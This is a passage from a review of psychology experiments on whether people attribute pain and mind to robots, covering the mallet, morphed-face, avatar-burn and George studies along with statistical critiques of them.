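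Clark and Fischer cite as evidence an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. On Clark and Fischer's account, the first answer makes sense for the character and the second for the machine. But both answers could be about the same thing, since people sell dogs and still think that dogs have feelings. A more informative result is that 38 per cent would not commit to calling Robovie either living or not living, and one described it as "half living, half not".

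Other researchers have questioned how much the theory explains. Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that it mixes two claims, that robots are depictions and that people think of them as depictions. Only the second would explain a pain rating, and supporting it requires evidence about people. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions* (2023) raises the problem that some people's emotions about robots motivate them as real emotions do. Someone who steps in to protect a robot, for example, is acting on their emotions in a way that theatregoers don't.

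The best defense of the ratings is that the human in these experiments is usually a character too, so the comparison is fair if everyone rates two characters. But a robot gives people more reason to set the story aside and think about the actual machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants rate both targets at 20 when uninjured and 60 when injured, except for a quarter who think about the actual machine and always give the robot 0. The robot then averages 15 when uninjured and 45 when injured. These averages suggest that the injury hurts the robot somewhat less than the human, but no participant judged that.

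The interaction in this example is (60 − 20) − (45 − 15) = 10, so a mixture of this kind looks like a discount. The face study found no discount, which is slight evidence against this explanation in that study. Researchers could test the explanation directly by publishing the spread of individual ratings as well as the averages, and by asking separately how much pain the character is in and whether the machine itself felt anything.

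Rueben (2023) argues that people may be unable to describe accurately how they are thinking about a robot, which limits what researchers can learn by asking them. People's behaviour is ambiguous too. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, studied a method in which researchers tell people to hit a robot and treat hesitation as a possible sign of empathy. Participants met Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, for about ten minutes. The experimenter then handed each of them a mallet, said that the robot was shatterproof and easy to repair, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. Anyone who stood up to do it was stopped before hitting the robot.

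Interviews with 65 of the participants showed that some hesitated because Pepper seemed like a social being. Others worried about how much the robot cost, had doubts about the mallet, needed a moment to understand the instruction or felt pressure from the experimenter. The length of a hesitation doesn't show which of these reasons caused it, so Riddoch and Cross recommend asking more open questions. That may be the best available option, even if Rueben is right that the answers will be incomplete.

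### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

When most people choose the lowest number on a scale, their ratings no longer show differences between them. This is called a floor effect. In the second experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, a robot that had no emotional abilities and suffered no harm received an average rating of 1.34 for its capacity for pain, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the average to be that low, at least 66 per cent of that group must have answered 1. They may include some people who are certain that robots feel nothing and others who only think it unlikely, but they all get the same score.

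A floor can also make an offset look like a discount. Suppose that people are generally reluctant to give robots high numbers, but both the human and the robot in the harmless picture get 0. The reluctance can't lower the robot's rating there, because 0 is the lowest number on the scale. It has an effect only when an injury raises the ratings, so the injury seems to add less for the robot. If Suzuki's harmless pictures got ratings close to 0 for both kinds of hand, some of the discount in that experiment could have arisen this way.

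Wieringa's team used a logarithmic transformation, which spreads out low ratings, and the same results remained significant. The transformation helps with the statistics but can't separate people who all gave the same answer. There may be no difference between them to find, since "no pain" is a real limit and people who choose it may mean exactly that.

Researchers could test whether people see differences between things they give the lowest rating by asking them to compare pairs, as the 2007 mind survey did. If people who give both a robot and a rock the lowest rating still pick the robot as more capable of pain, the scale missed a difference. It would also help to report the share of people who choose the lowest rating separately from the average among everyone else, which requires no new data.

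### Seeing one target or both

Having each person rate both the human and the robot (a within-person design) makes the comparison more sensitive because it largely removes differences in how people use the scale. Among Chin's students, those who gave higher pain ratings to untouched humans also tended to give higher ratings to untouched robots (r = .74), probably in part because some people choose higher numbers in general.

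The drawback is that participants can easily notice the comparison. Students who started with no opinion about robot pain could have formed one while viewing Chin's 240 pictures, or guessed which answer the researchers expected.

Using separate groups (a between-person design) avoids this problem but can hide a real difference. Someone who sees only a robot may judge its pain by the standards of robots, just as people call a mouse large without thinking it bigger than a small elephant. A 4 for the robot and a 4 for the human would then represent different amounts of pain. The gap may therefore look too large in a within-person design and too small in a between-person one.

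One experiment could measure both effects. Each person would rate either the human or the robot first, without knowing that a second target would follow, and then rate the other. The first ratings would allow a comparison between groups before anyone has compared the two targets. If the gap between the human and the robot grows once people have seen both, the increase measures the effect of comparing them. Scale labels that mean the same for every target, such as "as painful as a burn from a hot pan", could make people less likely to judge humans and robots by different standards.

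### One robot or many

If a thousand people rate NAO's pain lower than a man's, researchers can be confident about NAO and that man, but another robot might get quite different reactions. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people watched videos of humans abusing three robots. They often responded to a six-legged spider robot by assessing its technical abilities, and those who felt bad for it thought they had to justify the feeling. They saw the abuse of a two-legged robot as bullying, and one participant imagined a small child as the victim. The four-legged robot reminded them of an animal. If the study had used only one of these robots, its conclusions about how people respond to robots would have depended on which one.

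Adding participants doesn't solve this. In a simplified model, the uncertainty (standard error) in the average gap between humans and robots is

√(a²/k + b²/n)

where k is the number of robots, n is the number of people, a is how much the gap varies from robot to robot, and b is how much it varies from person to person. Take invented values of 10 points for a and 20 for b. With one robot and 400 people, the uncertainty is about 10 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of robot. With ten robots and only 40 people, it falls to about 4.5.

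The face study used ten robots, which is much better than one, but its statistical test compares the gap with the variation between students and ignores the variation between robots. The result therefore supports predictions about other students who see the same ten faces more strongly than predictions about other robots, especially the kinds the researchers deliberately left out. An industrial arm or a robot seal might produce a larger gap, a smaller one or none.

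A study with one robot can show that people sometimes rate a robot's pain lower than a human's. But comparing studies of different robots can't show how much the choice of robot matters, because the studies also used different injuries, questions and scales. Measuring that would take a single experiment in which participants rate dozens of robots and dozens of humans with the same set of injuries. The analysis would need to treat the robots and humans being rated as samples from larger populations, as it does the participants.

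## Do a robot's looks, expressions and story change the pain people see?

Several experiments have compared people's reactions to two or three robots, but none has had people rate the pain of dozens. The comparisons suggest that people attribute more pain to a robot whose face can show it, and that a human shape alone adds less than one might expect. A story about a robot can make people slower to hit it, though it isn't clear that they think the blow would hurt more. Many of these experiments measured unhappiness, anger or hesitation instead of pain, so there is little evidence on pain itself.

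### Beeping robots and talking robots

Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, had 81 students at New Mexico State University play a game in mixed teams of two humans and two robots. For 45 students, the robots were NAOs, the small humanoid from the suffocation videos. The other 36 had iRobot Creates, which have the body of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The NAOs sat on a table and greeted their teammates in English, while the Creates sat on the floor and beeped.

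The teams competed to guess the prices of household items. After each round, one player on the winning team gave all eight players a blast of noise, choosing volumes between 80 and 135 decibels. The player could use each volume only once, so somebody always got the loudest. In fact, a computer simulated the other players, and no student heard anything above 100 decibels. While they still expected another round, the students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the players "experienced pain from the noise blasts". The table shows the average ratings.

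| Players rated | Games with human-like robots | Games with machine-like robots |
|---|---|---|
| Human teammates | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| Robot teammates | 3.81 | 3.50 |
| Human opponents | 3.17 | 3.35 |
| Robot opponents | 3.96 | 3.41 |

Overall, the students attributed about as much pain to the robots as to the humans (F = 2.38, p = .127). But the difference between robots and humans depended on the kind of robot (interaction F = 4.74, p = .032). Fraune describes the students as attributing less pain to machine-like robots than to humans, and more to human-like robots. Nearly all of the interaction comes from the human-like robots. Averaged across teammates and opponents, the human-like NAOs scored 0.60 points above the humans, and the machine-like Creates scored only 0.08 below them.

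This is weak evidence that a human-like robot seems to feel more pain. It rests on a single question, and the interaction is one of 96 tests in Fraune's tables. About five of those tests would have p-values below .05 by chance even if nothing had any effect. Chance is a less likely explanation because Fraune predicted an interaction, but she expected students to see a smaller difference between humans and human-like robots than between humans and machine-like ones. Instead, the NAOs' ratings were further from the humans' than the Creates' were.

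The students also rated each player's general capacity for experience, with pain as one of four items. They gave robots about 3.8 out of 7 and humans about 5.6, and they rated the NAOs no higher than the Creates. This suggests that the NAOs' looks and speech didn't persuade the students that these robots could feel.

Before the game, the experimenter told the students that the robots heard in much the same way as humans and that the noise was comparably aversive to both. The students may have just repeated this in their ratings, which would explain the lack of an overall difference in pain. They still gave robots louder noise than humans on average, although they gave softer noise to robot teammates than to human opponents.

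### Faces that can show pain

Konijn and Hoorn compared robots with different faces in *Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness* (2020), the experiment with the "felt sorry" item. Each of 265 people watched one of six one-minute videos, which showed an actress, NAO, or Alice, a robot about as tall as NAO but with a flexible, skin-like face that can move. In three videos, someone mistreated the actress or robot, for instance by strangling, suffocating or slapping. In the other three, someone hugged, caressed and massaged the actress or robot.

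Viewers then rated, from 1 to 5, how much pain, fear, sadness, suffering, pleasure and relaxation the target felt. Konijn and Hoorn reversed the pleasure and relaxation ratings and averaged all six, so a higher score means worse feelings. After mistreatment, the actress scored 4.50, Alice 3.99 and NAO 3.67. The difference between the two robots was only just significant (p = .049).

The paper shows the scores for kind treatment in a graph without printing the averages. Over both treatments together, the three targets didn't differ significantly, so the robots presumably scored somewhat higher than the actress when people were kind to them. This sounds strange, but the scale makes it likely. Someone who thinks a robot feels nothing will answer 1 to every item. Reversing the two pleasant items turns those answers into 5s, and the total score becomes

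(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5) / 6 ≈ 2.33

The same person could give a happily hugged actress a score of 1. So part of the interaction between target and treatment may come from viewers who denied the robots any feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. Not all viewers can have done so, because even NAO scored well above 2.33 after mistreatment.

The gap between the human and NAO was also much larger than in the suffocation videos. NAO scored about one standard deviation below the mistreated actress, compared with 0.34 in those videos. The first figure assumes that the 0.12 Konijn and Hoorn print beside each average is a standard error, as it must be on this kind of scale. The scales differ, but this time viewers could also see the targets' faces. The actress could grimace and NAO couldn't, so some of the gap may come from NAO's rigid face and not from its being a robot.

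Alice's face moves, but it also looks more human than NAO's, as Konijn and Hoorn acknowledge, so either feature could explain the difference between the robots. Filming Alice again with her face switched off would separate the two explanations. Her moving face didn't measurably increase viewers' own empathy, which after mistreatment was about 0.7 points lower for each robot than for the actress.

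Other research also suggests that people use the face to judge how much a character can feel. In *Human nature in a virtual world* (2025), 213 people created 417 avatars (characters that represent them) and rated how much each could feel and act. Human-like eyes and skin were more strongly associated with perceived feeling than human-like limbs. But the participants had designed the avatars themselves, and may have given expressive faces to the ones they already imagined as having feelings.

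### Robots that act as if they feel

*EmoACT* (2025) describes software that generates emotions for the robot Pepper to display. People often rated the emotional Pepper higher than a basic version on experience, which the questionnaire measured with items on pain, pleasure and joy. Because the score combines these items, it doesn't show whether pain ratings rose as much as joy ratings. When Pepper displayed its emotions less strongly, its experience ratings didn't differ significantly from the basic version's. The researchers conclude that a robot has to show emotion often for people to recognise it.

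*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) offers less convincing results from a talking robot, NAO. It reports that people attributed more emotional states to a version that made remarks such as "I've felt frustrated", with averages of 20 against 19.26 (p = .048). But the test statistic printed beside that p-value, t(32) = 1.16, corresponds to a p of about .25, and the printed averages and standard deviations imply an even weaker result, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

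A robot's movement can suggest an inner life even if the robot has no face. In *ELEGNT* (2025), people watched a lamp-like robot that either moved expressively or made only the movements its task required. They described the expressive robot as having drives and needs, like a person or a pet, and tended to call a robot with little movement a "tool". Seeing needs in a robot is a step towards seeing pain in it, because something with needs can be deprived. But people also saw curiosity and attention in the lamp, and neither requires an ability to suffer.

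In *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, 40 people watched short clips of a humanoid robot and identified most of the emotions it displayed, including fear and sadness. This doesn't show that they believed the robot felt those emotions, because people can also recognise emotions in a drawing.

### Between a cat and a Rubik's cube

Comparing robots only with humans hides how much robots differ from one another. In *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (2021), Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues showed 163 students at the University of Udine seven two-second clips in which a man pushed, kicked or threw something. The targets included the humanoid Atlas, the four-legged Spot and a machine-like robot that looked like a cross between a Roomba and a Mars rover. After each clip, the students used nine-point picture scales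 to rate how they imagined the target felt.

| Target | Unhappy (1) to happy (9) | Relaxed (1) to activated (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Spot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Atlas | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |

The students rated the machine-like robot much like the phone and the cube, near the neutral middle of the happiness scale. They rated Spot and Atlas more like the human, and neither robot's happiness rating differed significantly from his. So the gap between two robots was larger than the gap between a robot and a human. Looking more human also didn't consistently make a figure seem unhappier. The cat seemed unhappier than the human, and Spot seemed at least as unhappy as Atlas, which has a humanlike body. The ratings may fit a scale from objects to animals better than one from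 machines to humans.

None of this measures pain directly, since a target can be unhappy or agitated without being hurt. Mattiassi and colleagues also acknowledge that the clips showed different actions. A robot with legs can stagger when someone shoves it, which a robot on wheels can't do in the same way, so the students may have been responding to the stagger rather than the legs. The man who got pushed may also have seemed better able to look after himself than the cat.

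### How human does a face have to look?

To isolate the effect of looks, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, used morphing software to make a series of pictures that differed only in the character's appearance. They blended the head of a mechanical-looking robot into that of a smoother humanoid robot in steps of 10 per cent, and then blended the humanoid into a photograph of a person. In the first of two experiments, 160 people recruited online rated every picture from 1 to 7 on five questions, including whether the character would feel pain if it tripped and fell on hard ground.

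From the mechanical head to the humanoid one, the ratings hardly changed. They began to climb only after some of the human photograph had entered the picture. Martini and colleagues described this with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

rating = a + bX, if X is below d

rating = e + cX, if X is above d

X is the picture's position in the series, d is the breakpoint, and b and c are the slopes before and after it. For pain, b was 0.05 and c was 0.59, so one step towards the human raised the rating about twelve times as much after the breakpoint as before it. Across the five questions, the breakpoint was at about 25 per cent human.

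A character seems to have needed to look more human for people to attribute pain to it than to attribute the other mental states. The mechanical head got its lowest rating for pain (1.61), and the pain ratings turned upwards about a step and a half later than average, then climbed the most steeply. The confidence interval for pain's breakpoint (14.00 to 15.48 on the picture scale) lies entirely above those for being alive, having a mind and being interesting to talk to, although Martini and colleagues conclude that the breakpoint was the same for all five questions because the intervals overlapped. They suggest that people may think a character needs something like skin to feel pain in a fall, which would fit the results on avatars.

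The threshold was different in the second experiment, in which another 158 people answered 39 questions about fewer pictures. It came at about 50 per cent human, and no later for emotions than for anything else. People therefore do not start to see a mind at a fixed amount of humanness. There may not be a threshold at all. In the first experiment, a smooth curve fitted the ratings almost exactly as well as the two lines did, although the two lines fitted much better in the second. The researchers also warn that the bend could result from joining two separate blends at the humanoid head, but if that were the whole explanation, the ratings should have turned upwards at the join and not some way past it. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Can Machines Think?*, found that people attributed more mind to more human-like partners in a straight line, with no threshold.

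If the threshold is real, the claim that more human means more pain would barely apply to robots such as NAO. Their faces are far less than a quarter human, and in that range extra humanness makes almost no difference. This fits the capacity ratings in Fraune's experiment, where NAO scored no higher than a vacuum cleaner's body. Alice may look human enough to have passed the threshold. Spot clearly doesn't, so its higher ratings must come from something a still picture of a face leaves out, such as the way it moves.

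### The uncanny valley

Very human-like robots also make many people uneasy. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when a robot is almost human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Researchers still don't agree on where it begins, according to *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*.

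People who find a robot eerie might attribute either more or less pain to it. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* summarises Gray and Wegner's explanation that realistic robots are eerie because their realism leads people to attribute feelings to them. If so, the eeriest robots should also seem the most capable of pain. But Wieringa and colleagues cite research suggesting that people sometimes cope with their unease by denying that a robot has a mind, which would make the eeriest robots seem less capable of pain.

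Ratings of the morphed faces rose steeply between the humanoid and the human. If unease made people deny pain, the ratings should have dipped somewhere in that range, where the faces were nearly but not fully human. However, Martini and colleagues didn't ask how eerie the faces were, so none of them may have fallen into the uncanny valley.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* did measure eeriness. Each of its 201 participants saw the abuse of only one robot. The two-legged robot got the highest eeriness ratings. Software that read viewers' faces through their webcams also detected the most anger at that robot's treatment, with an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per viewer, compared with 0.06 for the Unitree G1, a full humanoid, and 0.01 for the spider. On the questionnaire, viewers reported about as much anger at the treatment of the humanoid as of the two-legged robot (4.12 and 4.19), and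 less for the spider (3.04).

Unease evidently didn't stop people from getting angry on a robot's behalf. But this result doesn't quite match the uncanny valley Mori described, because viewers didn't see the two-legged robot as more human than the humanoid. The videos also differed in how people treated the robots. Someone tore off the spider robot's legs one at a time, which was the worst damage in the three videos but made viewers the least angry. That could be because the spider looked least human, or because the people in the other two videos laughed as they kicked and pushed the robots.

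Viewers can also feel angry without believing that the robot is in pain. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed written answers from the same 201 people. One viewer of the spider sharply distinguished a robot from an animal, which can feel pain. Some viewers of the more human-like robots also denied that the robots could feel, including one who wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." A human shape may therefore do more to upset people than to convince them that the robot is in pain.

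Any advantage a robot gets from its looks may also fade. In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, people attributed less mind to a human-like character as an experiment went on, and slightly more to a robot-like one. The researchers suspect that the human-like character's mechanical eye movements were worse than its looks had led people to expect, while the robot-like character did better than expected.

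### Stories and described abilities

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tested whether it matters what people know about a robot before something happens to it. They asked 101 people to use a mallet to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Some first read that its name was Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that he had recently enjoyed playing with other bugs. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group read nothing. Half of all participants saw the toy move beforehand, and half saw it lie still.

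On average, people waited 3.5 seconds before striking a toy without a story, 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the object with a history. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give p-values of about .09, which makes these differences less certain. The story made a clear difference only for toys that hadn't moved (6.5 seconds with a story, 2.6 without one). Movement by itself had no significant effect.

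Hesitation can have many causes, as the mallet experiment with Pepper showed, and someone who has just read that an object is behaving oddly might be wary of it. Darling and colleagues found some evidence that compassion played a part. People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others hesitated longer (6.4 seconds against 3.6), and among those who saw a motionless toy, this link appeared only if they had read a story. But neither story mentioned pain, and nobody asked participants whether the mallet would hurt the toy.

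Stories can also change what people see in a robot's face. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, participants learned, for example, that a robot reported children to the secret police or that it taught social skills to people with autism. They rated the robots' neutral expressions as more negative when the information was bad and more positive when it was good. Someone who has read that a robot is suffering might also see pain in its neutral face, though the experiment didn't test this.

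A description could affect pain ratings most directly by specifying what the robot can feel. The students in Fraune's experiment were told that the noise was as aversive to the robots as to humans, and they attributed about as much pain to both. Since every student was told this, the experiment can't show how much it affected their ratings. Wieringa's participants doubted that a robot could feel much pain even when they read that it could detect and simulate emotions. The two descriptions differ because a robot can simulate distress without feeling any, whereas finding a noise aversive means minding it.

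## Does seeing a robot harmed make people think it can feel pain?

People who read about a deliberate attack on a robot become slightly more willing to say that it can feel pain, though most still doubt it. This is odd because the attack gives them no new information about the robot's abilities. Wieringa and colleagues mention the real case of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that somebody beheaded in a Philadelphia park in 2015. Many people expressed sympathy for it on social media.

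### Why a wrong seems to need a victim

The usual explanation is the theory of dyadic morality, which Gray, Wegner and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, people understand every moral act, such as a theft, as involving a dyad, or pair, made up of a moral agent, who must be able to intend things, and a moral patient, who must be able to feel things, especially pain. This would explain why people blame a child less than an adult for the same act, since they think the child is less able to intend it.

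Suppose a man kicks a robot out of spite, and a viewer sees that he means to do harm and judges the kick to be wrong. If every wrong has a victim, the victim here must be the robot. A victim has to be able to suffer, so the viewer attributes that ability to the robot. This last step is called dyadic completion, and according to the theory it happens automatically.

In dyadic completion, people first judge that kicking a robot is wrong, and from that they infer that it feels pain. People normally expect the belief that something can feel to come first and lead to the conclusion that kicking it is wrong.

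The theory predicts that deliberate harm will have more effect than an accident, because an accident has no wrongdoer. The effect should be largest for things whose minds people doubt, since people already believe that an ordinary adult can feel pain. Kindness might have the same effect, because a kind act needs someone to benefit from it.

One objection to the theory is that people can think an act is wrong without thinking it made anyone suffer, either for the reasons Bartneck and Keijsers give or because the robot belongs to someone else. Its defenders can reply that people tend to imagine victims even for supposedly harmless wrongs. Wieringa and colleagues cite research in which people saw more victims in such cases when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think.

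### The harm-made mind

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested the idea in five experiments, four of them on victims that were not conscious. In one story, a nurse either did her job properly or deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In other stories, the victim was a corpse or a "highly complex social robot" called George, which a scientist stabbed with a scalpel. People who read about intentional harm attributed more mind to the patient, the corpse and the robot than people who read a version without it.

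The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* reports that participants saw the victims as more capable of emotion, hunger, self-control and planning, as well as pain. It is hard to see how a stabbing could be evidence that a robot plans ahead, even if it might remind people that the robot has sensors.

In the fifth experiment, harming a conscious victim had the opposite effect. Participants read about Sharon, an ordinary adult whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse thought Sharon was less capable of feeling pain and attributed less mind to her overall. Ward and colleagues concluded that harm leads people to attribute more mind to victims who seem to have little or none, but less to victims who clearly have one. They connected the decrease with earlier research on dehumanisation.

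The scales may have contributed to this pattern. Küster and Swiderska point out that the ratings of the robot, the patient and the corpse may have started close to the bottom, and Sharon's close to the top. If so, George's rating had little room to fall and Sharon's had little room to rise. That alone can't explain why harm changed either rating, but it suggests a more ordinary explanation than dyadic completion. If a strange or upsetting story makes people less sure of their answers, some will move away from the ends of the scale, which raises George's average and lowers Sharon's. One reason to doubt this is that unintentional harm, which can be just as upsetting, did not have the same effect in Ward's research.

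### Wounds without a story

Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, showed people images of robotic and human-like avatars, some with a wound on the face. People attributed more mind to the wounded avatars of both kinds, regardless of how much mind they saw in the unwounded ones. This doesn't fit the result for Sharon, since the wounds increased the mind attributed to human-like avatars too. It also suggests that the effect doesn't require a deliberate attacker, since a picture can show an injury without explaining who caused it. People may see a wound as painful and infer that the avatar can feel pain.

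In a later experiment, the same two researchers tried to separate the effects of injury and intention. Each of 253 people saw one picture of a human or robotic avatar with a hand reaching towards it. The hand held either a taser or a flower, and the avatar's face was either unhurt or had a moderately severe burn on one side. In a separate check with 28 people, everyone recognised the weapon and the flower, and all but one understood the intentions they stood for.

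Participants then rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the avatar could feel pain.

| Object in the hand | Avatar | No burn | Burn | Added by the burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taser | Human | 4.97 | 5.30 | 0.33 |
| Taser | Robot | 2.19 | 2.77 | 0.58 |
| Flower | Human | 4.32 | 5.97 | 1.65 |
| Flower | Robot | 1.93 | 2.45 | 0.52 |

Whether the avatar was human or robot affected the ratings far more than whether it was burned. Partial eta squared, the effect size used earlier for embarrassment, was .35 for avatar type and .04 for the burn. The burn still raised the ratings significantly (p = .002). Its interaction with avatar type was not significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the burn affected ratings of the human and the robot differently.

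Perceived pain did not differ significantly between pictures where the hand held a taser and those where it held a flower. The highest rating went to a burned human who was being offered a flower, which would be unexpected if malice makes people perceive more pain. These results are only weak evidence against dyadic morality. As Küster and Swiderska point out, a kind act also has a moral patient, so the theory might predict the same effect for the flower and the taser. Testing that would require a picture with no hand, which the experiment didn't include.

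The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect of the taser. The robot's average score across burned and unburned faces was 2.48 with the taser and 2.19 with the flower. A difference of 0.29 could easily be due to chance with about 63 people in each group, but later experiments with many more people found effects of about this size.

An unhurt human should score close to 7 for the ability to feel pain, but the unhurt human avatar averaged between 4 and 5. Some participants were probably judging a computer-generated figure rather than the person it represented. If so, it was also unclear to them whether the human avatar had a mind, and the experiment can't show how harm affects ratings of someone who obviously has one.

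The avatars also shared the same skin textures, which kept their expressions identical. A burn on that skin might make the robot look more like flesh, and the morphed faces in the previous section suggest that this could affect whether people think it feels pain. The wound would then change what people think the robot is made of, which has little to do with morality.

### George again

Wieringa and colleagues ran the largest tests with a robot, two experiments that used Ward's story about George. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. They suspected that the original story had exaggerated the effect because it described George as having "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing happiness, surprise and fear. So they wrote a second version in which he had no emotional abilities.

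In each experiment, participants read one of four stories. George either had emotional abilities or didn't, and his caretaker, Dr Richardson, either regularly oiled his circuits or regularly abused him. The first experiment had 429 participants and the second had 677. The table shows their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that George was capable of experiencing pain.

| Experiment | George's emotional abilities | Oiled | Harmed | Added by harm |
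|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.61 | 2.95 | 0.34 |
| 1 | No | 1.84 | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.14 | 2.73 | 0.59 |
| 2 | No | 1.34 | 1.57 | 0.23 |

Harm raised the average rating in all four comparisons, and its overall effect was statistically significant in both experiments. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of .01 in the first experiment and .02 in the second, compared with .08 and .14 for emotional abilities. Telling people that George could detect and show emotions raised his rating by two to three times as many points as telling them that someone abused him.

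The harm effect was also smaller than in the original research. The smallest effect Ward and colleagues reported was 0.38 standard deviations, while the effects here were about 0.24 and 0.29, calculated from the published F values. First results in psychology are often exaggerated, and the newer figures come from larger samples, so they are probably more accurate.

The emotional abilities don't seem to explain why the original effect was larger. Wieringa and colleagues expected harm to make more difference when George had emotional abilities, but this interaction was not significant in either experiment. A statistical model without the interaction also predicted the data better than one with it, by about ten times in the first experiment and about four times in the second.

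The result of the second experiment is slightly less certain. Harm raised the emotional George's rating by 0.59 and the unemotional George's by only 0.23. The researchers' main test used the logarithms of the ratings, which shrinks this difference. A rough test on the untransformed averages gives a p-value of about .1, which isn't significant but is lower than the published .24.

Some of the other changes between the experiments were meant to strengthen the harm effect. In the original story, Dr Richardson stabs George because he envies the robot's creator, so a reader looking for a victim could choose the creator. In the second experiment, Dr Richardson is the creator, and he knowingly harms George because he is bored with the work of keeping him running. This leaves George as the most obvious victim. The harm effect was slightly larger than in the first experiment, as dyadic morality would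 predict, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

People saw little capacity for pain in a robot even when they thought harming it was wrong, which is harder for the theory to explain. On a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), harming George averaged 2.72 in the second experiment and oiling him averaged 5.15. Whether he had emotional abilities made no significant difference to these ratings. After the abuse, the unemotional George averaged only 1.57 for the capacity for pain, so at least 43 per cent of that group chose the lowest possible answer. Many of them probably thought that Dr Richardson had done something wrong to a robot that couldn't suffer.

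Participants may have been thinking more about Dr Richardson than about George. They also rated Dr Richardson on a questionnaire about helping others and sharing their feelings, and those who had read about the abuse gave him much lower scores. This effect was far larger than the effect of harm on George's perceived pain (partial eta squared was .36 in the first experiment and .22 in the second). Wieringa and colleagues warn that people might dislike any harmful action, whatever its target, but the result still fits the view that abusing a robot is wrong because of what it reveals about the abuser.

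### More pain but no more mind

Ward and colleagues had found that the stabbing led people to attribute more mind to George in general. Wieringa's team also tested this by asking participants to rate George on 18 other capacities, such as fear and planning. Overall, participants who had read about the abuse gave almost the same ratings as those who hadn't.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, a method that divides the effect of one variable on another into two parts. The indirect effect is the part that goes through a third variable, here the capacity for pain. The direct effect is whatever is left, and the two add up to the total:

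total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

Experiment 1: −0.05 = 0.13 − 0.18

Experiment 2: −0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21

Harm raised the pain ratings, and people who gave higher pain ratings also saw more mind in George (the positive indirect effect). But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the abuse saw less mind in him (the negative direct effect). Both effects are statistically significant, but they cancel out. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both anthropomorphise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it.

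The researchers offer three possible reasons for the negative effect. People may deny that the robot has a mind to justify the harm. They may react automatically to the attack and then, on reflection, remind themselves that George is a machine. Or they may find a robot that responds to emotions eerie, and denying it a mind may make it less so. A study could test the second reason by encouraging some participants to reflect and preventing others from doing so.

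But the result may have a statistical explanation rather than a psychological one. Suppose reading about the abuse slightly raises people's ratings of George's capacity for pain and doesn't change their other ratings. Some people also see more of a mind in robots than others do, and rate them higher on every capacity. Now take two people who both rate George's capacity for pain at 3, only one of whom has read about the abuse. The one who read about it would probably have answered a little below 3 otherwise, so she is likely to be the more sceptical of the two and to give lower ratings for fear, planning and the rest. This difference appears in the analysis as a negative direct effect of harm, although the story hasn't lowered her opinion of George's mind.

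If this is what happened, the direct and indirect effects should be about equal in size and opposite in direction, as they were in both experiments. Dehumanisation could produce the same results, but only if its effect happened to be about as strong as that of the harm-made mind in both experiments.

Grundke, Stein and Appel (2023), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, also found a negative leftover effect of showing a robot in a harmful situation. They measured people's liking of the robot and empathy for it, and Wieringa and colleagues see the result as similar to their own. This second example makes the pattern more credible, but it doesn't rule out the statistical explanation, which could also apply to liking.

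Mediation analysis also can't establish that people decide a robot feels pain and then infer its other mental abilities. Participants gave all the ratings after the story, so they might have decided that George has a mind and then concluded that he can feel pain. In the experiment with the burned avatars, the viewer's empathy accounted for about as much of the burn's effect on perceived mind as perceived pain did (0.25 points for empathy and 0.30 for pain). Küster and Swiderska suggest that people may have to care about a victim before its pain affects their moral judgement.

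### When the perpetrator is a robot

If people infer suffering from wrongdoing, it might matter who the wrongdoer is. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, studied this by having a robot treat a person cruelly or kindly, instead of making the robot the victim. In their third experiment, 129 people each watched one of four short animations of an elderly man with either a human or a robot. In the cruel versions, the human or robot kicked the man in the back and he fell. In the kind versions, it ran to him as he began to fall and knelt beside him.

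Participants thought the man was more likely to suffer when the other figure was a human than when it was a robot (average ratings of 6.09 and 5.68, p = .016), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Their own empathy for him did not differ significantly between the two cases.

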